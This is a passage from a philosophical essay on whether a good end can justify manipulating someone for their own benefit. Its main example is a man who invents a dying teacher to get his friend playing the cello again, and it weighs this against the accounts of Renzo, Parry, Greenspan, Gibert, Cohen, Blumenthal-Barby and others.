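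Sládeček thinks a wife may do this but a government may not, because we let the people close to us do things that we don't let the state do. But Hurka's philosopher already thought he should be reading, so his later approval matches his earlier judgement. If Dana was content without music, she had no earlier judgement that her thanks could match.

Dworkin himself makes some concessions to paternalism that people later endorse. *Liberalism and Paternalism* (1994), a critique of his position, objects that he then places arbitrary limits on this endorsement. He does need limits of some kind, however, because otherwise Theo could argue in a circle:

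1. The lie was justified because Dana approves of the result.
2. She approves of the result because she loves playing.
3. She loves playing because of the lie.

Any manipulation that made people like where they ended up would pass this test, and the more completely it changed them, the more certain it would be to pass. Beth, whose dean had her brainwashed into loving work, is presumably delighted with the outcome. Callard makes a related point about assessing one's own values. If I ask whether something I value is valuable, I already assume that it is, which she calls "putting my finger on the scales".

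Dana's approval also depends on which way Theo pushed her. If he had tricked her into taking up pottery instead, she might be thanking him for that, and if he had left her alone, she might be grateful that nobody had interfered. Lichtenberg notes a similar problem in *Paternalism, Manipulation, Freedom, and the Good*. Because our preferences depend partly on the situations in which we choose, people who design those situations can't rely on our preferences to tell them which design to use. She concludes that designers need some view of what is really good for people.

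Theo's case likewise has to rest on the value of the cello, and Dana's thanks are at most evidence of that value. But he can't use the rest of Lichtenberg's argument, because the nudges she thinks are worth their drawbacks don't involve deception.

Dana's thanks may still be good evidence. Every love of music has a cause, and we don't usually dismiss a pianist's opinion of the piano because lessons produced it. If thirty years of playing convinced Dana, her opinion is based largely on the music itself. Her approval would count for more if she knew how Theo had got her to start, had a real chance to reject the result, and approved anyway. Rejecting it gets harder with time, because by seventy she has met most of her friends through playing, and calling it all a mistake would mean rejecting half her life.

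Theo could have given her a fairer chance by confessing after a few months, when she could still have stopped without losing much. If he kept quiet because he feared she would stop, he can't have been very sure that she had come to care about the music.

Even a well-informed person may approve of the outcome without approving of the manipulation. If a thief steals a woman's wallet, so that she misses her train and meets her future husband on the platform, she can be very glad of how the day turned out without thinking any better of the thief. Similarly, Dana can be glad that she plays and still think that Theo shouldn't have lied to her. If she approves of the lie as well, that is worth something to him. But he didn't have her approval when he told it, and he was gambling with her life on the chance that he would get it.

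### Starting for poor reasons

Theo has a better argument than Dana's gratitude, which is that people often take up valuable activities for reasons unlike the ones that later keep them going. They join a choir to meet someone, or read *Middlemarch* because it is on the exam. In *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration*, Katsafanas (2019) recalls that he used to detest running but liked being outdoors and clearing his mind. He kept at it, trying to make himself enjoy it, and came to love running for its own sake. If starting for other reasons didn't spoil running for him, perhaps it needn't spoil the cello for Dana.

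Callard's account of aspiration, the work of acquiring a value one doesn't yet fully grasp, strengthens this argument. People can fully appreciate music only after they know it well, so the best reasons for playing mean least to those who haven't begun. Theo's honest case in (a) may be sound and still fail to motivate Dana. She seems to need something other than the real value of music to get her started.

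Callard describes a student in a music class who wants to appreciate symphonies but doesn't yet, and who promises herself chocolate if she listens a little longer. Callard also observes that learners pretend, even to themselves, to enjoy work they don't enjoy. If it is acceptable for a learner to bribe and fool herself for the sake of a value she can't yet see, a friend might think it acceptable to do the same to her.

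But the student knows what she is doing. Callard (2016) explains in *Proleptic Reasons* that such a learner is aware of a defect in her appreciation and feels the need to improve it. The chocolate serves that aim, and as Katsafanas says, she would reject any inducement that didn't. Dana, in (b), is trying to comfort a dying woman, not to find out what is good about music. When she learns that nobody is dying, her reason for playing disappears rather than deepening into a better one.

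Callard thinks the student acts on a special kind of reason, which combines what appeals to her now with what will move the person she hopes to become. Katsafanas doubts that we need this idea. He thinks his own reasons for running were ordinary ones that changed as it got easier and he noticed more to like about it. Even if he is right, his case still differs from Dana's. His reasons were true from the start, since he really was outdoors and his mind was clearer, but Dana's first reason was a falsehood that Theo had made up.

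Good helpers also work differently from Theo. Callard says that parents, teachers and lovers "assist, rather than substitute for" a learner's own activity. The learner gradually needs less of their help, as a child learning to ride a bike replaces her teacher's support with her own balance. Dana can't decide to rely on Theo's lie a little less each week, because she doesn't know that she is relying on it.

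Dana could still gain the good despite Theo's lie. Callard allows that aspiration can begin by accident. A man who happens to end up in Osaka, where the food is exceptional, may become interested in cooking, although a lasting passion will usually take a lot of work. Thomason explains in *Aspiration*, a review of Callard's book, that even deciding to become a parent is only one moment in a longer change. Theo's lie could start such a change in Dana. If a phrase comes out beautifully in her second month and she starts working to make it happen again, she has begun to aspire, and the appreciation she eventually gains will be her own.

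Schools are a harder comparison, because a bored fourteen-year-old who has to read Shakespeare may have no wish to appreciate him. Hurka regards this as mild coercion that can lead pupils to see the value of what they read. Sládeček adds that the lessons can be justified even if pupils don't come to see it, since people who never take to Shakespeare may still judge that schools should teach him. But Theo hid what he was doing, while a school is open about making the lessons compulsory, and a decent teacher tries to show what is good about the plays. The pupils are also children, whom adults have to bring up in some way, and Dana is an adult.

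Theo could have honestly offered Dana a poor reason to play the cello. He might have said that he couldn't explain from the outside what she was missing, but that if she tried six lessons, he would buy her dinner after each one. Dinner is a bad reason to play, but it is a real one, and Dana would know why he was offering it. She might start for the dinners and continue because she enjoyed playing Bach. She might also say no, and then Theo would have to decide what to do about his true belief that she was missing something.

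## Why might manipulation be wrong when it benefits its target?

Suppose everything goes as Theo hoped. Dana believes the story about her dying teacher, takes up the cello again, comes to love it for its own sake and never regrets going back. If he has still wronged her, something other than the outcome must explain why. Philosophers have several explanations of what is wrong with manipulation, which imply different verdicts on cases like this.

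### A lie that does no harm

Harm to the target is the obvious explanation for why manipulation is wrong, since manipulators often gain at the target's expense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions manipulative relationships that end in abuse, advertising that costs people money, and political manipulation that weakens democratic institutions. But if manipulation were wrong only because it harms the target, Theo would have done nothing wrong. He would not even have had a reason to prefer an honest method that worked equally well. According to the entry, this view has few if any defenders. The entry adds that showing that nudges benefit people doesn't settle the debate about them, even though it would if the view were right.

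Someone who favours the harm explanation could argue that Theo's lie did harm Dana. She may have spent a fortnight grieving for a woman who was in excellent health, which was bad for her even if thirty years of music are worth far more. But suppose Theo had told her a cheerful lie instead, that her teacher once called her the most gifted pupil she ever had. Dana would have been happy for a week and booked a lesson. Nothing in that version harms her, but most of us would still think he shouldn't have said it.

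Being deceived may be a harm in itself, however pleasant it feels, but we still need to know what is bad about it, and the answer will have to come from one of the other explanations. Manipulation might also be wrong because it tends to end badly, so people should avoid it as a matter of policy. Dana's complaint would then be that Theo took a chance with her life, and that complaint gets weaker the better his evidence was.

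Harm can still make an act worse when the act is wrong for another reason. If Dana had hated her lessons, what Theo did would have been worse.

### Using a person's own reason

The lie about Dana's teacher is more likely to be wrong because of the means it uses than because it interferes with her liberty. Cholbi (2016) points out that some of Mill's remarks suggest that paternalism targets a person's liberty, understood as the capacity to act as one desires, while others emphasise that certain means of moving people are wrong. The lie hardly interferes with Dana's liberty in this sense, because once she thinks her teacher is dying, she wants to play and does.

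Massimo Renzo develops this thought from Kant's principle that we must never treat the humanity in a person merely as a means. His argument in *Why Manipulation Is Wrong* (2025), which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes at some length, goes roughly like this:

1. A manipulator arranges things so that the target's own reasoning leads her to do what he wants.
2. Her capacity to respond to reasons survives, but he has put it to work for his ends.
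3. That capacity is central to her humanity, in Kant's sense of the word.
4. So he uses her humanity as a mere means.

This fits Theo's lie well. The lie works only because Dana is loyal to her old teacher. Theo has used that loyalty, one of the best things about her, to get her to the cello, which is partly why she would be so angry if she knew.

Still, Renzo's account seems designed for selfish manipulators. Theo wants nothing for himself, and Irving, who lied to keep Tonya from returning to an abusive partner, was helping her keep to a decision she had already made. Renzo answers that someone who manipulates you towards your own goal makes your happiness his end, but does not treat you as "free to choose whether to pursue your own ends and how". He still imposes an end on you, which is that you should succeed.

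Renzo is right that wanting the best for someone isn't enough to respect her. A man who hides his dog's pill in cheese may care only about the dog's health, and this is a good way to give a dog a pill. But a woman who found out that a friend had been managing her like this for years would have a complaint that the dog can't have, even if it had made her healthier. It also matters that people are free to drop their goals. A man who has trained all year for a marathon may decide in the last week not to run it. If his wife keeps him going with invented praise from his coach, she takes that decision away from him.

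It is less clear that "imposing an end" describes what went wrong. A swimming coach also makes her pupil's success her end and relies on his reasoning to achieve it, but she imposes nothing on him by explaining what is wrong with his stroke. Renzo's *Manipulation and Practical Agency* describes manipulation as a distinctive interference with the way autonomous people should ideally exercise their agency, and the coach doesn't interfere with that. So the difference must lie in how Irving pursued his end. He chose a method that worked only as long as Tonya didn't know about it, which left her no chance to accept or refuse it.

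Suppose Tonya had told him months earlier to say anything, true or false, if he ever saw her packing a bag. If he then told the same lie for the same end, it would be odd to accuse him of imposing anything on her. Renzo can accept this, since Tonya would have chosen how to pursue her goal. His reply works because of what he says about choosing whether and how to pursue a goal. The account was originally attractive for its idea of being used for someone else's ends, but that idea explains little once the manipulator and the target want the same thing.

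On this account, the value of the end makes no difference in itself, though it may matter whether the target already has that end. If Dana has been meaning to play again, Theo at least doesn't turn her agency against her own purposes, but he does if she is content without music, however valuable playing would be.

Shlomo Cohen (2025) doubts that manipulation has to be disrespectful. In *Manipulation and Respect for Persons*, he thinks that manipulators treat people rather as if they were machines, but he denies that this must involve the disrespect of treating them as objects. He argues that we can treat people as rational and still use some soft power on them, and that play can influence people without reasoning with them or disrespecting them. Manipulation can even promote respect, through politeness or by shielding someone's privacy. For example, a host who sees that a guest is close to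 tears might pretend that a kitchen drawer is jammed and ask him to come and help.

The guest will probably be grateful, so it is hard to argue that manipulation is always disrespectful. But the host gives him cover to leave the room, which he urgently wants to do, while Theo's lie gave Dana no cover for anything she wanted to do.

### Whose good is it to use?

Some philosophers think the manipulator shows disrespect by trusting his own judgement over his target's. Seana Shiffrin argued in 2000 that a paternalist substitutes his own judgement or agency for another person's, in matters that are legitimately hers to control, because he regards his own as superior. This can be insulting even when he is right that it is superior. Theo may well know more than Dana about what music would do for her, but he acted as though that entitled him to decide how she spent her evenings.

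Shiffrin's account assumes that some matters are a person's own to control, even when someone else would handle them better. The philosopher Jonathan Parry offers one way to understand this in *Why paternalism is wrong (when it is wrong)* (2026). He holds that competent people have a right to control how others may use their *good*, much as they do with their bodies or property. In his view, people who try to benefit someone without adequately consulting her are trespassing, and they treat her as if she lacked rights that she has.

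A comparison with property makes the unfamiliar phrase "using someone's good" clearer. If a neighbour lets himself into your garden while you are away and replants the borders, he has trespassed, even if the garden has never looked better. You might forgive him when you see the roses, but the good result doesn't mean he had your permission.

Theo acts for Dana's good whether he lies to her or gives her his honest reasons. When he gives her his reasons, he also consults her, because she can hear him out and say no. He couldn't have consulted her about the lie, because asking her permission to say that her teacher was dying would have revealed that it wasn't true.

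A lot depends on how much consultation is adequate. Daniel Groll earlier claimed that a competent adult has a right to be the only one who acts solely or overridingly for his own good. *On the Normative Connection Between Paternalism and Rights* (2022) calls this the right to self-beneficence and argues that Groll has misidentified the right people have. Groll's right seems far too strong if taken literally, since a stranger who feeds your parking meter just before the warden arrives would infringe it. Parry can presumably say that the stranger has good grounds to think you would welcome the coins, and that such a small favour calls for no further consultation.

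Parry's theory is about paternalism, so it can't fully explain what is wrong with manipulation, which need not be for the target's sake. It adds a further complaint against benevolent manipulators. Oddly, this means that by acting for Dana's sake, Theo gives her a complaint that she wouldn't have against a swindler. His good intentions therefore aren't purely a point in his favour, although she would have plenty of other complaints against the swindler, who would probably still be the worse of the two.

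Not everyone accepts that people have this kind of authority over their own good. Joel Feinberg thought that advocates of paternalism wrongly put a person's good above her right. *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* examines his arguments, which it considers the best available, and concludes that no case against hard paternalism, which interferes even with the voluntary choices of competent adults, succeeds. The paper suggests that if Feinberg was wrong to rank a person's right above her good, we should return to something like Mill's utilitarian liberalism and ask what makes people's lives go well.

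### Who knows best?

A utilitarian can still object to manipulation because people who manage other people's lives tend to do it badly. In *Evaluating Manipulation*, Sunstein (2025) thinks that Kantians and welfarists, who judge acts by their effects on people's welfare, should agree that manipulation is wrong. Kantians object that it deprives people of agency and insults their dignity. Welfarists object that it replaces the choices of the people affected, who probably know more, with the choices of outsiders who probably lack critical information.

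This explains why a lot of meddling fails. Dana may know that lessons always made her anxious, or that she has been saving her evenings to learn Portuguese, and Theo may know neither. But the argument is about what is likely. Suppose seven in ten of Dana's decisions about her free time turn out well, and only six in ten would if Theo made them for her. She is then better off if he leaves those decisions to her. Still, those averages are weak evidence about the one decision that he has thought hard about and got right. When we stipulate that the end of a manipulation is genuinely valuable, we pick out the cases in which the outsider was right about the main thing, and the welfarist objection loses much of its force in those cases.

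Even if Theo knows that playing the cello would be good for Dana, he could still be wrong that it would be better for her than what she would give up for it, such as learning Portuguese. Manipulating her also cuts him off from the best source of further information, Dana herself. If he gave her his reasons and she turned him down, he would learn something from how she responded. But he can't infer that she likes the lessons from her attendance if she goes because she thinks her teacher is dying.

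Manipulators also have trouble telling whether they know better. *Why Libertarians Should Take Paternalism Seriously* traces the idea that people are the best judges of their own good back at least to Mill, and reports that Jason Hanna finds several common objections to paternalism unsatisfying. Experts do know better about some things. An actuary can work out how much a thirty-year-old must save to retire at sixty, but not whether she would rather travel now and work until she is seventy. If we allowed people to manipulate others whenever they knew better, people who only thought they knew better would do it too.

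That is a strong reason to have a general rule against manipulation, but it is less satisfying as an explanation of what was wrong with what Theo did to Dana. If he really did know what was good for her, she can object only that people in his position are usually wrong, and he can reply that he was right.

### The terms of a friendship

Dana would more likely say that friends don't do this to each other. Greenspan takes this sort of complaint seriously. She thinks a manipulated person with a legitimate grievance is objecting to unfair terms of social exchange, and she compares manipulation to price-fixing. We constantly adjust to each other's moods, hints and signs of approval without thinking about it. This gives us a good deal of power over each other, and a manipulator takes more than his fair share.

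The unfairness Greenspan has in mind concerns power over someone's choice, not profit. It can therefore be present in Theo's case, even though he is benevolent and, unlike a price-fixer, gains nothing. She says the target can object to someone imposing his own agenda even if it is "a wiser or more worthy agenda" than the target's.

Her account nevertheless leaves more room for kind manipulators than Renzo's does. Teachers may feign enthusiasm because we have put them in charge of motivating pupils, and a friend may steer our attention away from our troubles because we expect friends to cheer us up. We set up these exchanges ourselves, so we have little to complain about. Greenspan thinks the target similarly has little to complain about when the terms were unfair to begin with, as when a subordinate who can't get her boss to listen lets him believe that her idea was his.

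The value of the end matters only indirectly in these cases. We give teachers some licence to manipulate pupils because pupils benefit, but only as far as the role requires. Greenspan imagines Ulysses's crew using the chance to mutiny while he is tied to the mast at his own request. He had given them some control, but not nearly that much. Similarly, Dana presumably lets Theo jolly her along and nag her a bit, but she never gave him permission to invent a fatal illness.

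Greenspan discusses Annette Baier's test, under which trust is appropriate if it would survive learning which of one's traits the other person is relying on. A manipulation can pass this test and still be objectionable. In one of Greenspan's cases, colleagues put a professor with famously high standards in charge of a tenure committee because they want someone else to be seen criticising the candidate. The professor values her high standards and even shares her colleagues' opinion of the candidate, but she resents being their puppet. Similarly, Dana is probably glad to be someone who would drop everything for a dying teacher, and she may agree by now that she ought to be playing, but she might still resent that Theo used her loyalty to get her to play.

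Greenspan also thinks trust gives the target some leverage. A manipulator may not care when told that he has failed to respect his target as a reasoning agent, but he is more likely to care if she stops believing him, because he needs some trust to keep manipulating her.

An account of this kind must specify which terms are fair, not just which are usual. In a family whose members have always manipulated one another, nobody expects candour, but a new daughter-in-law could reasonably object. Greenspan leaves some of these questions open, including what authority anyone can have to manipulate third parties.

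Marcia Baron looks at the manipulator's character instead. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she treats manipulativeness as a vice of excess in how, when and for what ends a person tries to influence others. The opposite vice is holding back when one ought to speak up, for instance by letting a drunken guest drive home. A good end counts for something, because wanting a friend to have music in her life is a better reason to interfere than wanting her money. But the method matters too, and using a story about a dying woman to interest the friend in chamber music is excessive.

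### Is the manipulation itself the problem?

Sophie Gibert thinks it is a mistake to look for what is wrong with manipulation as such. According to her Reductive View, manipulation is wrong if, only if and because it influences someone's practical reasoning, other than by providing additional reasons, in a way that infringes a right they have against interference other than a right against manipulation itself.

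Parmer (2024), in *Manipulation in Work and Play*, goes through the examples Gibert's argument relies on. A saleswoman shows a customer the suits first, so that he will be willing to pay more for a tie afterwards. A lawyer calls an expert witness who is charismatic and a family man. A basketball player taunts an opponent about playing it safe until he tries something reckless. All of them make someone else's reasoning worse, but Gibert's intuition is that none of them does anything wrong in any respect.

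Parmer replies that such tactics are more controversial than Gibert allows. Even if they are permissible, he thinks manipulation can still be wrong "by default", meaning that it always needs a special justification. In competitive activities, conventions provide that justification because they make possible goods that the participants share, such as the pleasure of a good game. Gibert also mentions a negotiator who gets a hostage taker to surrender by playing on his fragile masculinity, and says that nobody owes the hostage taker an apology. Parmer answers that nobody owes him an apology for arresting him either, yet we still think locking people up needs a justification.

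Gibert's examples from competition do little to justify what Theo did, whoever is right about basketball. Both players know that each will try to unsettle the other, whereas Dana didn't know she was in a contest.

Parmer adds that people complain about manipulation all the time, and that Gibert needs to explain why so many of them are mistaken about what is bothering them. This may be less of a problem for her than he thinks, because people could be using "manipulative" much as they use "underhand", to cover several different wrongs without saying which.

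Parmer's objection that Gibert's appeal to rights is ad hoc is harder to answer. In her example, Molly and Sue are both interested in Tom, who isn't tall. Molly tells Tom, truthfully, that Sue has only ever dated tall men, hoping he will wrongly conclude that Sue isn't interested in him. Gibert suggests that Molly violates Tom's right not to be misled. Parmer calls this ad hoc because Gibert has no general theory of rights against interference, and he doubts that any such theory could forbid misleading people while permitting manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly says that the rights Gibert appeals to should be ones we already have reason to believe in.

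If Gibert is right, the value of the cello doesn't affect whether most of what Theo did was wrong, since people can benefit from infringements of their rights. He misled Dana about her teacher, and if she had a right not to be misled, he infringed it. It is less obvious which right protects people from undeserved guilt, as in (c). Or suppose he had said "I bet you couldn't get through the Elgar now", knowing that she can never resist a dare. If Dana has no right that her friends not play on her pride, then on this view he would have done nothing wrong. Many of us wouldn't blame him either, but perhaps only because the wrong was trivial.

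Cohen (2025) is more sceptical still. *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation* accepts that manipulation is often morally bad but argues that it isn't inherently wrong, even pro tanto, because no wrong-making feature, such as deception, exploitation or disrespect for autonomy, is present in every case. This reason isn't enough on its own. Every manipulation could be wrong for one reason or another without all of them being wrong for the same reason, just as every patient with a disease may have symptoms even if no symptom is common to them all.

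So he needs examples of manipulation with nothing wrong with them, and he gives some. Manipulation, he says, acts as a "social lubricant" that helps people cooperate and understand each other where rational persuasion would be useless or make matters worse. He counts it as manipulation to calm someone's insecurities by non-rational means so that a conversation goes more easily. He concludes that manipulation is not even typically bad, and that it seems so only because we think of the most extreme examples.

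Whether most manipulation is harmless depends on how much we count as manipulation. Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, describes an ordinary morning as a series of manipulations. You have set your alarm clock ten minutes fast to hurry yourself up. You tell your small daughter that dressing faster than you will show she is finally a grown-up, pick clothes that will impress people at work, and give your grouchy landlord a big smile. If all this is manipulation, then most manipulation is harmless, just as most lies would be harmless if we counted every "Fine, thanks". But Cohen later grants that smart clothes don't normally count. If we keep the word for trickery, pressure and the like, the smile doesn't count either, and the typical case looks much worse.

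Even if Cohen is right, Theo would still have to justify lying to Dana, though he wouldn't have to justify manipulating her as such.

### What a good end changes

The table sorts the explanations by what happens to the wrong when the end really is good for the target.

| Why the manipulation is wrong | Effect of a good end |
|---|---|
| It harms the target | Removes the wrong, if she gains overall |
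| A worse-informed person replaces her choice | Reduces it, and nearly removes it if he knows better about everything relevant |
| It shows an excessive readiness to influence others | Reduces it, though a bad method still counts |
| It uses her reason for an end she had no say in | Leaves it unchanged, though there is less to complain of if the end was already hers |
| It puts the manipulator's judgement in place of hers | Leaves it unchanged |
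| It uses her good without her permission | Leaves it unchanged |
| It takes an unfair share of power and betrays trust | Leaves it unchanged, unless his role includes a licence to manipulate |
| It infringes some other right | Leaves it unchanged, unless that right only protects her from harm |

Explanations based on autonomy mostly imply that a good end leaves the wrong of manipulation unchanged, although a lie that serves a person's own commitments reduces her autonomy less than one that doesn't. Noggle's Mistake Account is harder to classify, because it traces the badness of manipulation to the badness of mistakes, and some mistakes turn out well. On Cohen's view, manipulation isn't wrong as such, so a good end has no such wrong to remove.

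Several of these explanations can be true at once. If Theo's lie was disrespectful and a swindler's lie is both disrespectful and harmful, then Theo's lie was less bad, but the music doesn't make it any less disrespectful. He also seems to have betrayed Dana's trust in him as a friend, and the betrayal is no smaller because the lie worked out well for her.

Someone who defends a manipulation by its results may be claiming either that the results make it less objectionable in itself or that they provide a good reason for it despite the objection. These claims are easily confused. Speeding on an empty motorway is less bad than speeding past a school because it puts fewer people at risk. A driver who speeds past a school with a bleeding child in the back seat puts other people's children at the same risk as any other speeding driver would, but he has a very good reason. When Theo says that Dana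 got thirty years of music out of his lie, he would like to show that the lie was less objectionable in itself, but he is mostly claiming that he had a good reason to tell it.

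## When can the value of the end justify manipulation?

Theo may have had a good reason to lie to Dana, but it may not have been good enough to justify the lie. A valuable end could count in a manipulator's favor in three ways. It could outweigh the wrong of the manipulation, make the manipulation not wrong at all, or leave it unjustified but make the manipulator less to blame.

### Outweighing, removing and excusing

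The usual example of a good end outweighing the wrong of manipulation is an interrogator who tricks a captured terrorist into revealing where her bomb is. If the wrong is outweighed but not removed, he may have something to put right afterwards, even though lives depended on the trick. Similarly, a man who misses a friend's wedding to drive a stranger to hospital has done the right thing, but he should still apologise to his friend.

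The bomber case shows that something can outweigh the wrong of manipulation, but not that a benefit to the person manipulated can. The people who benefit are strangers the bomber is about to kill, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions her evil intention as another factor that might outweigh the wrong. Dana, by contrast, isn't about to hurt anyone.

Plays and games are the usual examples of removing the wrong in manipulation. An actor who makes an audience weep for a king who never existed has no reason to wish he had done it by honest argument, and a footballer who tricks the goalkeeper into going the wrong way owes her no apology. These tricks are innocent mainly because the people tricked chose to take part, rather than because the end is valuable. A bad play wrongs its audience no more than a great one does, because both audiences came to have their feelings played on. If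 the same actor stopped people in the street and falsely sobbed that his daughter was missing, they could complain however good the performance was.

An excuse reduces blame for manipulation without justifying it. Suppose a nurse at the end of a double shift tells a frightened patient that a procedure never hurts, when two minutes of explanation would have calmed him just as well. She shouldn't have said it, but she was exhausted and meant well, so we blame her less than a colleague who said it to get home early. Her good aim still gives her no reason to say the same thing tomorrow.

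On Marcia Baron's combined view, some situations, such as a game or a play, defeat the presumption against manipulation, so the manipulation isn't wrong. In other situations the wrong remains, but a strong enough reason can outweigh it. Theo isn't in a game or a play, so he needs a reason of that kind, such as preventing a great harm when no less wrongful means will do.

### How much good, and compared with what?

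Writers have proposed several conditions that justified manipulation should meet, and a medical case alongside Dana's makes them easier to assess. Blumenthal-Barby describes a competent patient, here called Leo, hesitating over a psychiatric drug. His doctor knows that without it he will later lose the ability to make important medical decisions. She therefore describes the benefits both before and after the risks, a tactic he would probably object to if he knew about it. Blumenthal-Barby thinks this infringes his autonomy at the time but may be justified because it protects his autonomy later.

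An obvious condition is that the benefit must be large. The philosopher Thomas Hill, whom Stokke discusses, holds that people have a right to make the decisions that deeply affect their own lives, and that others may override this right to "avert a major disaster". In one of Stokke's examples, a husband who fears that his wife may kill herself tells her there are no sleeping pills in the house. He plausibly meets Hill's condition. In another, a woman hides information from her roommate so that the roommate won't call an ex who is bad for her. She meets the condition only if their getting back together really would be a disaster. In a third, a doctor who wants a patient to exercise and sleep more says she will almost certainly go blind otherwise, though the risk is minuscule. The doctor doesn't meet the condition.

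Theo doesn't meet it either, since a life without the cello isn't a disaster. Leo's doctor has a better claim, because Leo stands to lose control over his own treatment.

Stokke also asks whether it is harder to justify lying to a suicidal person than to a murderer at the door looking for his victim. If it is, one explanation is that two duties count against the husband's lie, the duty not to lie and the duty not to interfere with people's decisions about their own lives. Only the first counts against lying to the murderer, because his plans concern somebody else's life. On this explanation, a lie for the hearer's own good needs a stronger reason than a lie that protects a third party from the same harm. Others think the two lies are equally permissible, and a consequentialist will find it hard to disagree if both save a life.

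The benefit must also be likely, and greater than honesty would have achieved. Suppose playing again would be worth 100 to Dana. The lie has a 60 per cent chance of getting her to take it up for good, and an honest conversation has a 40 per cent chance. The lie is then worth 60 on average and the conversation 40, so only the difference of 20 counts in favour of lying, though Theo is inclined to count the whole value of thirty years of music. He must still subtract Dana's grief for her teacher and the damage if she finds out.

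Leo's doctor also has a strong, honest alternative. She can tell him she is worried that without treatment he is likely to lose the ability to decide such things for himself. If she hasn't tried that, she can't reasonably call the sandwich a last resort.

If she has given him her best reasons and he still hesitates, the sandwich may really be the last resort. But his judgement is now better informed, so overriding it is harder to justify. The last-resort condition therefore permits manipulation most readily when the target's own decision deserves the most respect. The condition makes more sense when the obstacle is something other than the target's judgement, such as panic or an emergency that leaves no time to explain.

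### Consent and competence

Unlike a large benefit, prior consent can remove the wrong. In *Paternalism and Rights*, Groll (2018) describes Fatima, who is losing her hearing and wants to drive to a very loud concert. Her friend Rob hides the car keys. If the keys are hers, he violates her property rights. But Groll thinks Rob wrongs her even if the car and keys are his, because he acts for her good without caring whether she has authorised him to. People can give this authorisation without saying so. We generally assume that our friends welcome presents and surprise parties, and in Groll's view a kindness becomes morally doubtful when we think the person wouldn't welcome it, or don't care whether they would.

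Theo can't assume that Dana would welcome a story about a dying woman. If Dana had asked him to use any trick he liked to get her playing, he would have a real defence. Leo might likewise have asked his doctor, during an earlier illness, to present the drug in whatever way would get him to take it. That request would give the doctor a much stronger defence, but Leo is still competent, and a competent person can usually withdraw permission. That is hard for him to do if he doesn't know she is manipulating him.

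Groll's requirement applies only to people who are competent to make the decision. A father who won't let his ten-year-old daughter go to the concert doesn't need her permission. Dana is an adult who can manage her own evenings. Leo may lose his competence one day, but his doctor can't treat him now as if he had already lost it.

Competence matters most in cases of dementia. Suppose a woman in a care home asks every afternoon when her husband, who died six years ago, will be home. If a carer tells her he is dead, she may grieve as though hearing it for the first time, and ask again tomorrow. If the carer says "He'll be late tonight", she settles down to her tea. Groll's account explains why carers may act for her good without her authorisation, at least in matters she can no longer decide, but it doesn't show that they may tell her anything they like.

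People lose competence unevenly. A woman who can't manage her savings may still know that she doesn't want a bath, and a lie that gets her into one overrides a decision she can still make. Carers also often have honest alternatives. If she asks for her late husband, they can ask her what he is like, or say that she must miss him. Lying is easiest to defend when these alternatives have failed and the truth would only hurt her, and much harder to defend when it mainly saves the staff trouble.

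It also matters whether the lie is meant to influence what she does. Stokke doubts that all kind lies are manipulative, and gives the example of a doctor who hides the seriousness of an illness to keep a patient from becoming depressed. The doctor deceives the patient but isn't obviously trying to get the patient to do anything. Telling her "He'll be late tonight" is similar, but telling her "Your husband rang and said you must take your tablets" uses her love for him to control what she does. Stokke allows that even a lie meant only to comfort may reduce someone's control over their life by distorting their picture of it. That loss is smaller for a woman who can no longer retain an accurate picture, but there may still be some, and she might have had firm views about it while she was well.

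### What the relationship allows

Blumenthal-Barby doubts that calling an influence "manipulation" can tell us whether it is permissible. She would have us look at the following:

- **Options:** whether the influence significantly blocks any of the person's options or makes them burdensome.
- **Awareness:** whether the person knows that someone is influencing her deliberately, and how.
- **Attitude:** what she thinks, or would think, of that kind of influence in that setting.
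- **Relationship:** what she could reasonably expect from the influencer, what he owes her, and whether the influence would damage the relationship, for instance by implying that she isn't capable or equal.

People can then judge similar methods differently. Blumenthal-Barby expects few people to object when a shopkeeper arranges his display to draw attention to the expensive goods, or when a wife buys a new lawnmower because she knows that her husband, who loves tools, will want to use it. But people may well object if a doctor gets a woman at high risk of breast cancer to take a preventive drug by telling her how her risk compares with most women's, because relative risks sound more alarming. They may also object if a government pumps the smell of fruit through the vents of trains and buses to improve people's diets. We expect shopkeepers to try to sell us things, whereas a doctor should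 help us decide according to our own values.

A person's attitude can matter as well. In another of her examples, two doctors show the same patient the same frightening video of what may happen without surgery. One thinks it will help him appreciate the consequences in a way that talking can't, while the other thinks he is an idiot who couldn't follow an explanation. The patient senses each doctor's attitude, and only the contemptuous doctor damages the relationship.

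Theo leaves Dana's options open, but she doesn't know what he is doing, would object if she did, and expects better from a friend. Leo can also still refuse the drug, but he doesn't see what the doctor is doing and would probably dislike it if he did. The doctor owes Leo more than Theo owes Dana, since part of her job is to support his decision-making. Her manipulation is harder to justify than Theo's in that respect, even though its benefit counts more strongly in its favor.

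Blumenthal-Barby acknowledges that what people would think of an influence depends partly on how we describe it. Suppose a surgeon quotes survival rates instead of death rates. A patient may object if she hears that the surgeon did this to make her more likely to consent, but approve if she hears that the surgeon thought the operation suited her values and didn't want to frighten her. Both descriptions may be true. Theo would no doubt describe his influence on Dana as reminding her how much her teacher meant to her.

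### Could the manipulator say what he did?

The political theorists Keith Dowding and Alexandra Oprea have a test that makes it harder to hide manipulation behind a flattering description. They ask what the influencer would say if he meant to tell the target everything relevant truthfully, including his reasons. A cafeteria manager could say that he put the healthy food at eye level because people tend to choose what they see there, and he wants them to eat well. A supermarket manager might have to say that he put certain products at eye level because their makers paid the most. The more embarrassed the influencer would be to say this, and the more the target would feel manipulated on hearing it, the more manipulative the influence is.

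Theo's statement would be something like "I told you she was dying because I knew you'd drop everything for her, and I want you to have music in your life." He could hardly say this without squirming. Leo's doctor would have to say that she put the side effects in the middle so he would dwell on them less, because she was afraid of what would happen to him without the drug. She would also be uncomfortable, though probably less than Theo, and some patients would forgive her.

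Embarrassment is an unreliable measure because a shameless person feels none and a shy person can be embarrassed by their own generosity. The target's reaction is more useful, but Dowding and Oprea expect people not to feel manipulated if they agree with the reasons behind an influence. That may be right when people are influenced to eat salad, but Dana could agree entirely that she should play and still be furious about the lie.

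The disclosure also has to stay hypothetical. Telling the guest of honor about a surprise party in advance would spoil the surprise, and if the police told a widow why they had lied about her husband's death, they would cause the pain they meant to spare her.

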